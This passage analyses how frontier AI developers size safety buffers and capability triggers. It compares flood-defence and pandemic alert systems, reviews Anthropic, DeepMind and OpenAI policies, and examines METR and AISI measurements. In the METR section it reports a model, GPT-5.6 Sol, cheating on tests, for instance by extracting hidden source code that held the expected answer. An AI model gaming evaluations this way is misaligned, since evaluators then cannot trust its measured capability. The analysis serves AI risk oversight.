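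According to Haasnoot and colleagues, measures of an outside cause, such as sea level, usually change earlier and with less random variation than measures of how well a defence is working. But measures of performance may be more convincing to the people who have to act, because they show a problem that those people are responsible for. Reported bank capital, like the closure count, is a late signal.

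False alarms also use up some of the Barrier's limited closures. The agency sometimes closes it as a precaution because it isn't sure how high the tide will be. The plan assumes that by 2040 every forecast will be accurate to within 20 centimetres. If forecasts are less accurate, the agency will make more unnecessary closures and may have to raise the upstream walls sooner.

The planners could start work before deciding how fast the sea would rise. They later cut their worst case for 2100 from a rise of 4.2 metres to 2.7 metres, but this didn't change what they needed to do in the next few decades. In all their scenarios, the next step was to repair and raise the existing defences. The plans for faster and slower rises diverge only after the sea has risen by more than 50 centimetres.

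For the same reason, the agency is trying to secure land for every possible barrier site until it chooses one. It will pay for land it may not use, but it won't have to start looking for a site after the decision. Haasnoot and colleagues similarly suggest using weak signals to begin studies and prepare people for a decision. Their example is the Dutch flood programme, which responded to signs of faster sea-level rise with more research before it changed any construction plans. An early-warning level for AI could work the same way. A false alarm wastes much less if the developer has only designed a safeguard, hired staff or reserved equipment than if it has finished the whole response.

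All this is easier in London than in many places. The existing defences are very good, and modest improvements can keep them adequate for decades. The sea also rises slowly enough for planners to notice a mistake and correct it.

### Austin's hospital-admission triggers

Epidemics are a closer parallel to AI capability because both can grow exponentially while a response takes effect. *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that Austin began using in May 2020. The city wanted to minimise days of costly restrictions while keeping patients from overwhelming its hospitals.

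It had four alert stages. The triggers below come from the version that the researchers calculated in October 2020, and each is a seven-day average of new covid-19 patients admitted to hospital. The last column shows how many people each infected person would infect if nobody were immune:

| Stage | Daily admissions | Example of restrictions | New infections per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Below 10 | Advice on masks and distancing | 2.29 |
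| Yellow | 10 to 20 | Some limits on bars and indoor dining | 1.87 |
| Orange | 20 to 120 | No indoor dining or medium-sized gatherings | 1.45 |
| Red | Above 120 | Stay-at-home order | 1.02 |

The researchers considered several indicators and chose new hospital admissions because they gave the clearest early sign of a surge. Confirmed cases rose and fell with the amount of testing. Deaths tracked the spread of the virus better, but lagged it by several weeks. The number of patients in hospital depended partly on how long each one stayed.

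They also had to choose which limit to base the triggers on. Austin's hospitals could take 1,500 covid-19 patients, but only 331 of them in intensive care. About 30 per cent of the patients needed intensive care, so it would fill up first, and the triggers had to protect those 331 beds.

The basic calculation is like the one for capability. If demand would double twice before a restriction worked, the trigger would have to be at a quarter of capacity. Yang and colleagues used a simulation because each new stage changes the growth rate, and because chance and immunity also affect the course of an epidemic.

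They simulated 300 possible epidemics over the following year and searched for the triggers with the lowest total cost that kept at least 95 per cent of the epidemics within capacity. They assumed that a day in each stage cost ten times as much as a day in the stage below, and that the city would stay in a stage for at least two weeks. They then tested the triggers on 300 new simulations, alongside four other policies:

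| Policy | Trigger for the red stage | Median days in red | Chance of exceeding intensive care capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised, four stages | 120 admissions a day | 14 | 2.7% |
| Optimised, yellow and red only | 90 admissions a day | 65 | 1.7% |
| Optimised for all hospital beds | 200 admissions a day | 0 | 20% |
| Based on France's system | 60% of intensive care beds occupied | 39 | 38% |
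| Based on Harvard's reopening criteria | 25 new cases per 100,000 people a day | 42 | 0% |

The French triggers did worse than the optimised ones on both measures. People usually enter intensive care some time after infection, so bed occupancy rises late in a surge and falls late. A city that relies on it starts restrictions too late and keeps them too long. Lowering the trigger would start restrictions earlier but add even more days of them.

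The two-stage result is good evidence for intermediate levels. Without the orange stage, the median time in red rose from 14 days to 65. But the four-stage policy shortens the time in red by making the time in orange much longer. On 1 January 2021, for example, 85 per cent of the simulated epidemics were in orange and the rest in red. Whether that is better depends on the assumption that a day in red costs ten times as much as a day in orange.

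The intermediate stages also slow the epidemic's growth, which gives the city more time before it reaches the next trigger. An early-warning level for AI doesn't add time in this way, because the developer's models keep improving as fast as before after it crosses the level and starts building safeguards.

### What happened in the winter

In October 2020, Austin's hospitals cut their estimate of intensive care capacity for covid-19 from 331 beds to 200, because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. The researchers recalculated and found the orange and red stages needed to start earlier. They had been checking their assumptions every week, and this was the only change that required new triggers.

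The city feared that announcing the lower triggers would undermine public trust, so it waited until admissions began to rise, when there was still time to win support. It moved to red on 23 December, and the number of patients in intensive care peaked just below 200 on 12 January, 20 days later. The red stage lasted 48 days, until 9 February. The simulated median was only 14 days, although the simulation had assumed 331 beds.

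The hospitals only just stayed within capacity, and one winter is too little evidence to confirm a 95 per cent guarantee. Yang and colleagues, some of whom worked for the city, also point out that Travis County, which includes most of Austin, had 73 covid-19 deaths per 100,000 people by March 2021, compared with 161 for Texas as a whole. The system may have contributed to the lower death rate, but Texan counties also differ in age, income and health, so the comparison can't show how much.

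The triggers also depended on people following the rules. The simulation assumed that each stage would reduce transmission as much as similar restrictions had earlier in 2020. If people had become less willing to comply, the triggers would have been too high.

An earlier study of Austin, *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges*, identified one way that hospital admissions can give a false alarm. An outbreak in a nursing home can send many people to hospital at once and trigger a lockdown, even if the virus is not spreading quickly elsewhere. A developer could make a similar mistake by taking a model's sharp improvement on one narrow set of tests for a general advance.

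### What each regime can measure

None of the three regimes has a precise figure for everything in the calculation:

| | Reactor | Thames | Austin |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The quantity** | Pressure, read continuously by calibrated instruments | Sea level, from tide gauges; rare storm tides estimated statistically | Daily admissions, as a guide to infections |
| **Its rate** | Bounded by analysing possible accidents | Known for the past, very uncertain for the future | Estimated from recent data; changes with behaviour |
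| **The limit** | Fixed by the plant's design | Set by the height of the defences and the chosen level of protection | Intensive care beds; fell from 331 to 200 |
| **The response time** | Seconds, and can be tested | About 30 years, revised from 20 | About three weeks in the winter of 2020–21 |

Frequent measurement makes up for some of this uncertainty. The Environment Agency will review the estuary about six times in the 30 years it allows for a new barrier, and can improve the existing defences if the sea rises faster than expected. Austin had new figures every day during a three-week response. A developer that tests every three months will get only two or three more results while building safeguards that take eight months.

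All three regimes can also compare what they measure with the limit. Reactor pressure and its safety limit are both in bar, and the tide and the top of a flood wall are in metres. In Austin, the researchers knew roughly what share of patients needed intensive care, so they could convert admissions into occupied beds. A developer that measures time horizons has no similar way to convert them into the chance that someone will use its model to make a weapon.

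## Safety buffers in the policies of frontier AI developers

Anthropic's September 2023 policy, the first of this kind, specified the size of its safety buffer. Anthropic planned to set its triggers low enough that effective compute would have to grow sixfold between a trigger and the level of concern. It would test models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training runs, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. If a model crossed a trigger before the safeguards for the next level were ready, Anthropic would pause. By February 2026, it had withdrawn both the buffer figure and the general promise to pause.

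### What the 6x buffer covered

Suppose a test finds a model just below the trigger. By the next test, effective compute may be four times higher, which leaves little of the buffer:

```
left at the next test  = 6 / 4 = 1.5x
time to use it up      = 365 × ln 1.5 / ln 12 ≈ 60 days
```

The 12 in the second line is an assumed growth rate of 12x a year. At 9x a year, which Anthropic used as an illustration in 2026, the remaining 1.5x would last 67 days.

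These figures use only the compute rule. If effective compute grows at a steady 12x a year, it will grow only 1.9x in three months, so the calendar test would come before the one triggered by compute. That would leave a buffer of 3.2x, or almost six months of growth.

But growth is much faster than this during a large training run. Suppose a 90-day run ends with 12 times the effective compute of the last model tested, and the total builds up evenly. The run passes 4x on day 30 and 6x on day 45, so the last 1.5x takes only 15 days. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) allowed about a month for the tests and the decision that follows. In this example, the model would pass the limit before the results were in, unless Anthropic paused the run to wait for them.

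Anthropic sized the buffer to cover testing. It made the buffer larger than the interval between tests "so model training can continue safely while evaluations take place". Sixty days is far too short to build safeguards that take eight months, and Anthropic relied on the pause for that. If a model crossed a trigger, Anthropic would do one of the following:

- **Safeguards ready:** switch them on and continue training.
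- **Trigger set too low:** pause, write new evaluations and revise the policy before continuing.
- **Model close to the next level:** pause until it had defined that level and put the measures for containing such a model in place.
- **Model already past the next level:** lock down the weights, consider deleting them, and find out how the tests had missed it.

Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and allowed for loosening the rules in an extreme emergency, such as when a rogue state is close to causing a catastrophe.

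The scheme was consistent because a developer that stops training also stops its own models from getting closer to the limit, so the buffer doesn't have to allow for the time needed to build safeguards. The halt will be long, however, if the developer starts building them only at the trigger. Anthropic's policy had a hard trigger but no separate early-warning level, although the company was already preparing the next set of safeguards when it published the policy.

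### Why Anthropic gave up the figure

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024) repeated the commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but it dropped the 6x buffer and lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six.

Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found some lapses. It finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic methods for getting the best out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step or try several times. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish a 6x buffer. Anthropic conceded that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions" and that it had relied on rough ones. It thought this posed little risk while capability rose smoothly with scale, but that it might need quantitative predictions later.

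Anthropic lengthened the testing interval from three months to six because the shorter deadlines had pushed its teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. The 12x growth rate gives a rough idea of how much this reduces the safety margin. With a 6x buffer, testing every six months leaves 1.7x in the worst case, or about 80 days of growth, compared with almost six months under the old interval. The extra three months use up a factor of 1.9 in effective compute, so the longer interval is worthwhile if rushed tests would underestimate a model by more than that. However, Anthropic judged the risk of serious under-elicitation to be low, which weakens its case for the change.

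The new policy replaced the buffer with a burden of proof, which version 2.2 kept. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous level before the next full round of tests, even if outsiders found ordinary ways to improve it. If Anthropic couldn't show this, it had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold. It activated its ASL-3 protections under this rule in May 2025.

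Placing the burden of proof on the developer creates a buffer without anyone choosing its size. Poor tests make a model harder to clear, so the developer acts earlier, which is the safer error. But a developer can't predict when its evidence will stop being good enough, so it can't count back from that date to decide when to start building safeguards. The rule also depends on who judges the evidence. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy did so.

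Some parts of the 2025 policy did give advance notice. If a model was just below a threshold, the responsible officer could limit further training to less than another 4x until the safeguards were ready. For AI research, Anthropic also set a checkpoint well below the two capability levels that worried it. A model reached this checkpoint when it could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, and Anthropic aimed to have its ASL-3 security finished or nearly finished by then.

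That checkpoint functions as an early-warning level, though Anthropic doesn't call it one, and it comes with a measurable scale and a specific piece of work. In 2023, a similar level of autonomy would have automatically required ASL-3 safeguards, but Anthropic later decided that models at that level didn't need them.

### The withdrawn promise to pause

In 2025, Anthropic still promised to pause training if a new model was at least as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security and that security wasn't ready. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ended this general commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

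Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving what it calls a highly capable model. In version 3.0, this meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | Evidence required | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and is ahead | "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model" | To delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
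| Its rivals are careful | "strong evidence that all competitors" with such models, or about to have them, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To delay until its own protections are at least as good |
| A rival has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that it is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |

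The table leaves out the case that worried Anthropic, in which a close rival has weaker safeguards. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The conditions also leave out biological weapons, unless the same model can speed up AI research dramatically. Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections against such misuse. But the policy wouldn't require a delay if a model became able to help experts create a new pathogen, even though Anthropic thinks this capability calls for stronger protection across the industry.

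Under the 2025 rules, Anthropic had to add safeguards if it couldn't show that a model was safe. Under the new rules, it has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. It expects often to lack that information, so uncertainty can now excuse it from delaying.

GovAI had a mixed response to the change. It preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It also noted that the new published reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

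Anthropic has since revised the policy several times. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, added that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. Anthropic described this as a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. Anthropic also redefined a highly capable model. A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the overall pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automation. The second test would not be met if AI was doing much more of the research but the overall pace of progress stayed the same.

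### What the calculation loses

Without a pause, models keep improving while staff build the safeguards, and the buffer has to cover that time as well. Using the 4x interval, growth of 12x a year, one month to decide and eight months to build:

```
with a pause:     4x × 1.2x          ≈  5x
without a pause:  4x × 1.2x × 5.2x   ≈ 26x
```

The old 6x buffer was therefore adequate as long as Anthropic kept its promise to stop. Without the promise, the buffer would have to be more than four times as large. If it stayed at 6x, a developer that discovered the crossing with 1.5x left would pass the limit after two months and finish its safeguards after nine, about seven months too late.

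A developer that gives up the pause can compensate by starting work on safeguards earlier, and Anthropic's new policy could help with this. Under the policy, the company publishes a roadmap of safety goals with target dates and intends to grade its own progress in public. In February 2026, for example, it set a target of 1 January 2027 for building an internal system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programmes combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished on 6 October 2026, after seven and a half months instead of the planned ten and a half.

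One early finish is weak evidence of how accurate Anthropic's estimates are, particularly as it had only moderate confidence in the date. A long record of planned and actual dates would show how far its estimates tend to be out, which is the figure needed to set the margin for lead time. The roadmap goals are not hard commitments, and Anthropic can change them, but it has said that it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it can't meet it.

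### Pausing without a trigger

In November 2026, nine months after withdrawing the promise, Anthropic did pause. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company stopped the general release of new advanced models and delayed the start of its next training run from November to January. The extra six weeks would let it move technical staff to safety work and set up systems to better protect model weights. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for research on its successors.

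At 12x a year, six weeks of growth comes to about 1.3x. Six weeks is a useful addition to a buffer but much shorter than the eight months of building time in the example. Anthropic accepted a real cost. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delays as costly, and the company had listed its shares on the stock market less than two weeks earlier.

No capability threshold triggered the training delay, which Amodei called a proactive step rather than a response to a particular risk. A developer can therefore slow down without having promised to. But people outside the company cannot include such a pause in the calculation beforehand, because they don't know when it will happen or how long it will last.

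In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that AI developers need to slow down, but he calls stopping or pausing development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is also preparing a policy framework on the pace of development.

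An enforced legal cap on the growth rate would help with the third premise of the sizing argument, the bound on growth, because a developer could calculate its buffer from the cap.

The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks very small. On this view, the standards Anthropic hopes others will copy are still far too low, and Anthropic speeds up the race by staying near the front. If that's right, a better-sized buffer would help only with dangers a developer knows how to guard against.

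### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, also used a figure of 6x, but as an interval between evaluations, whereas Anthropic's 6x was a buffer. DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. If a model crossed a trigger placed only 6x below the limit just after one of these tests, no buffer would remain by the next. DeepMind promised an adequate buffer but didn't say how large it would be.

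Version 3.1 of DeepMind's framework, from April 2026, has alert thresholds and a tier of tracked levels below the critical ones. Either could serve as an early-warning level. But the framework gives no buffer size, and DeepMind can revise the thresholds after a model sets off an alert. DeepMind may also wait until a model reaches a level before choosing the mitigations.

Revising a threshold after an alert can be reasonable, because the alert may have been false. Anthropic's 2023 policy also allowed this, but it required Anthropic to stop training until it had written new tests and published the change. Without a rule like that, a developer under pressure to release a model can decide that the threshold was wrong and carry on.

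Leaving the mitigation open creates a more basic problem. A developer can't calculate when to start work that it hasn't chosen. Take the invented 32-hour limit again, with a doubling every four months, tests every three months, one month to decide and no margin. The warning level depends almost entirely on which safeguard the developer turns out to need:

| Safeguard | Building time | Warning level |
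|---|---|---|
| An update to an existing classifier | 2 weeks | 15 hours |
| Classifiers with much of the groundwork done | 7 months | 4.8 hours |
| Security against the most capable states | 2 years | 15 minutes |

An alert at 8 hours would be early enough for the first safeguard and much too late for the other two.

DeepMind stays flexible because it is difficult to foresee which mitigations will suit much more capable models. A developer that committed too early might build the wrong ones. Anthropic came to a similar view and now regards lists of controls for future levels as "overly rigid". It prefers to describe the argument that a developer should be able to make about the remaining risk.

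A developer could stay flexible and still have a usable trigger by provisionally naming the slowest safeguard it might plausibly need and setting the warning level for that one. If a quicker safeguard turned out to be enough, the developer would have started some planning too soon. London's flood planners accept a similar drawback when they try to secure land for every possible barrier site.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

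OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, has two levels in each of three areas:

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| **Biological and chemical weapons** | Gives meaningful help to people with basic training in making a known threat | Helps experts create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes one without human intervention |
| **Cybersecurity** | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of significant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step |
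| **AI self-improvement** | Is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, or makes a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
| **When OpenAI needs safeguards** | Before deployment | During development as well |

OpenAI's High and Critical levels are limits, and it didn't set either by working out how long the safeguards would take. High can still act as a warning for Critical. In cybersecurity, OpenAI had about seven months between its first High model and its first Critical one. But it didn't plan that interval, which depended on how fast its models improved and could be shorter in another area.

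The framework is stricter at the Critical level than at the High level. OpenAI is supposed to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough for that level. A developer that puts off choosing safeguards therefore risks having to stop when it reaches Critical.

OpenAI also allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and satisfy itself that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Anthropic's 2026 conditions depend on whether rivals are behind or careful, while OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival has made such a release. Under either policy, anyone sizing the buffer has to predict what other companies will do.

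On 18 August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI said that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It still used the existing Critical level when it classified Astra two weeks later. By November, its procedures had changed further. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: a model is first trained and tested in isolation, then used by employees for practical work, and finally released. The model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage.

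Unlike rules that apply only at release, these reviews cover internal use, because a model has to pass one before employees start to rely on it. OpenAI can also hold back a single model without stopping all its research, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But a review can only show that a safeguard is missing, so OpenAI still needs an earlier trigger to have the safeguard ready by the time of the review. Because training comes before the first review, isolation and monitoring have to work when training starts.

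### How the policies scored

In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, scored twelve developers' policies against 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. It covered testing frequency and buffers, among other subjects. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A developer that combined the best practices from all twelve policies would have scored 52 per cent.

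The study measured what developers had written down, so a company with a vague policy and careful staff would score badly. Vagueness still matters, because outsiders can't check a buffer if nobody has stated its size. Almost none of the developers had specified capability thresholds for pausing development. The study appeared before Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause, so even the highest score dates from when the promises were stronger.

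### The European code and the date of the next tier

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for several of the figures that these policies leave out. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed it.

A signatory must have at least one risk tier that its models haven't reached, and it describes the safeguards that each tier would require. Its safety margin must allow for weak tests, failed safeguards and improvements to the model after testing. The signatory must also estimate when it will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier it has reached so far. It can give this estimate as a range or a probability distribution, but must explain its assumptions.

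A developer that can forecast when its models will reach the next capability tier can size its safety buffer without a capability scale. It counts back the lead time from the earliest date it considers reasonably likely. Suppose a developer expects its models to reach the next tier in twelve months but sees a 5 per cent chance that they will get there within six. Deciding takes one month and building the safeguards takes eight, so the lead time is nine months. If the developer used its central estimate, it could wait three months before starting. To have a 95 per cent chance of being ready in time, it should have started three months ago.

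The Code doesn't require this last step. A developer can publish a forecast and a list of safeguards without saying how long the safeguards will take to build, so readers can't tell whether it started soon enough. A regulator could check this if the developer also published an estimated building time for each safeguard and the date work began.

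## Triggers when capability and its growth are poorly measured

Whether a developer counts back from a forecast date or down from a limit, it needs to know how fast its models are improving. For software tasks, the best-known estimates come from METR. When it enlarged its set of test tasks in January, METR (2026) published doubling times for the 50 per cent time horizon over three periods, and the longest was more than twice the shortest. For a limit of 32 hours and a response that takes 12 months, they give very different warning levels, before any margin:

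| Period of the trend | Doubling time | Warning level | First model above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 8.8 hours | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 4.6 hours | Claude Opus 4.5 (December 2025) |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 1.9 hours | o3 (April 2025) |

The last column uses measurements on the new tasks and the dates METR first listed each model, both from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A developer tracking the best available model would have started work ten months earlier with the fastest growth estimate than with the slowest.

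If the developer chooses the 8.8-hour level and capability then doubles every 89 days, capability reaches the limit in five and a half months and the safeguards are six and a half months late. If the developer instead chooses the 1.9-hour level and capability doubles every 196 days, the safeguards are ready 14 months before they are needed.

The estimates differ mainly because growth seems to have sped up. The trend since 2019 includes GPT-2 and GPT-3, which come from years when growth was slower. The trend since 2024 leaves those years out but is based on fewer models, and METR gives no confidence interval for it.

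The choice of tasks also affects both measured capability and its measured growth. For models since 2023, METR's old tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days and its new ones 131. The new tasks lowered the readings for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent, so the measured growth between them was faster. They also raised o3's reading from 94 minutes to 121, which put it above the 1.9-hour (114-minute) level. Anyone watching for that level in 2025 with the old tasks would have seen no crossing until August.

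### Readings near the top of the scale

METR calculates a time horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures:

```
chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)
```

Here t is the time a task takes a skilled person, h is the time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is 50 per cent. To estimate h, METR needs some tasks that the model usually passes and some that it usually fails.

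METR's task suite has too few tasks that the best models of 2026 fail. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR has human timings for just five of those. No task takes more than 30 hours, so the 32-hour limit in the example is longer than any task in the suite. METR warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable.

Claude Opus 4.6 had a reading of 12 hours, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or 15 months of growth if capability doubles every four months, which is more growth than the 12-month buffer allows for.

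The reading also depends on how METR analyses its results. In a March review of its method, METR (2026) found that excluding publicly available tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 7.2 hours, and that correcting for errors in the estimated task lengths lowered it to about 7.6 hours. Either change alone would put the model back below the 8.8-hour warning level.

The horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9 if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, because a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50 per cent success at a longer task. METR considers all these results compatible with its wide intervals, and thinks the choice of tasks is a bigger source of error.

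A wide interval matters little while a model is far from the limit. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave an interval of 75 to 350 minutes and judged the model a low-risk, incremental improvement. That interval includes the worked example's 4-hour warning level, so the model may or may not have crossed it, but the whole interval is well below the hard trigger, which was 9.9 hours with its margin. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR's interval was 8.5 to 55 hours. This includes both the hard trigger and the limit, so the developer can't tell from the result whether it has to stop.

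With GPT-5.6 Sol, the reading depended on how METR scored cheating. The model exploited faults in the tests or broke their rules more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
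|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend and benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones and could not fully automate AI research. That conclusion may be right, but a test is much less useful as a tripwire if testers need the trend to interpret its results, because a tripwire also has to catch models that depart from the trend.

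A developer should decide how to score cheating before it sees the results. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a test of ordinary software work, but for a cyber tripwire, breaking out of the test may be the skill the developer is worried about.

### Growth faster than the forecast

In November 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends.

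With the November estimate, the 32-hour limit and 12-month response time would give a warning level of 11.3 hours. At the February rate, capability would grow from 11.3 to 32 hours in seven months, five months before the safeguards were ready.

AISI had checked whether its February estimate depended too much on any one model by leaving out each in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This was a reasonable check on the past trend, but it couldn't show whether the trend was about to change. AISI doesn't yet know whether the two newer models are an isolated jump or part of a faster trend. Both models are also close to the limit of what AISI's tasks can measure. Only six of the tasks are eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt.

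Later evidence suggests faster growth at Anthropic, where METR examined internal data from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

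If the example's four-month doubling time shortened by the same factors, the warning level would fall as follows:

| Speed-up | Doubling time | Warning level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 4 hours |
| 1.3 times | 3.1 months | 2.1 hours |
| 2 times | 2 months | 30 minutes |
| 3 times | 1.3 months | Less than 4 minutes |

This assumes that a speed-up in Anthropic's benchmark results would carry over to time horizons. METR also cautions that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that its measure may exaggerate real improvement because it uses tasks that are easy to check. Readers can't fully judge the evidence because Anthropic removed from the published report most of what METR found most useful.

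People outside the company were less likely to notice the change. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a single jump at Mythos, with the earlier pace otherwise unchanged, could explain the released models alone. The unreleased models make that explanation much harder to defend. A regulator or rival that estimates growth from public models may therefore set its triggers too high.

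In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that such forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He cites OpenAI's data on its own research tasks, which are messier than benchmark tasks. From June to October, the length of research task that models completed 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's results predict.

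If Naam is right, a developer that relies on benchmark trends will build its safeguards too early. His evidence is most relevant to triggers for automated research, because it comes from that kind of work. It is weaker for cyberattacks, because an attacker who can try repeatedly may not need a model that succeeds 80 per cent of the time.

### A jump between two tests

Capability can also pass both a trigger and the limit between two rounds of testing. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules by playing. It doesn't test a dangerous capability, but its scores in 2026 rose fast enough to illustrate the problem:

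| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| About 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

Suppose a regulator had set a trigger at 10 per cent and a limit at 50 per cent, and tested the best available model every three months. It would have found a score of 1.5 per cent in early June and 62.7 per cent in early September. Monthly testing would have caught Opus 5 between those tests, about six weeks before Astra. Anthropic's models went from 1.5 to 30 per cent in less than eight weeks.

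*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, suggests one reason for sudden gains. Once a frontier model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. Its score can therefore stay near zero while its grasp of the rules improves, and then rise quickly.

Some of the gain may also come from a change in the test. Around the start of June, ARC Prize began using a prompt that encouraged models to carry notes from one move to the next. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* says that ARC Prize would not retest six earlier models because this would cost about $40,000.

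### Capability that a test leaves out

The software around a model can affect its score as much as the prompt does. The official test software for ARC-AGI-3 discarded a model's private reasoning after every move, and deleted the oldest part of the game record when it grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record instead.

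OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize also found a large effect. With similar features switched on, Astra's best score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent. ARC Prize still reports the lower figure because it comes from software that treats every developer's model alike, which makes comparisons fairer. A tripwire should use the higher figure, since users will have those features.

Testers also limit how many tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) a model may use. AISI allows 2.5 million for each of its cyber tasks. In longer simulated attacks, it allowed up to 100 million and found that performance would probably still improve with more. It keeps the lower cap so that it can compare models over time, and because the best models would otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. A developer could use tests with a low cap to estimate growth,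 and tests with a generous one to check whether a model has crossed a trigger.

Even a thorough test misses what users later get out of a model with better prompts and with software that helps it plan, remember and check its work. The developer may also keep improving the model. In AISI's tests, a later version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before.

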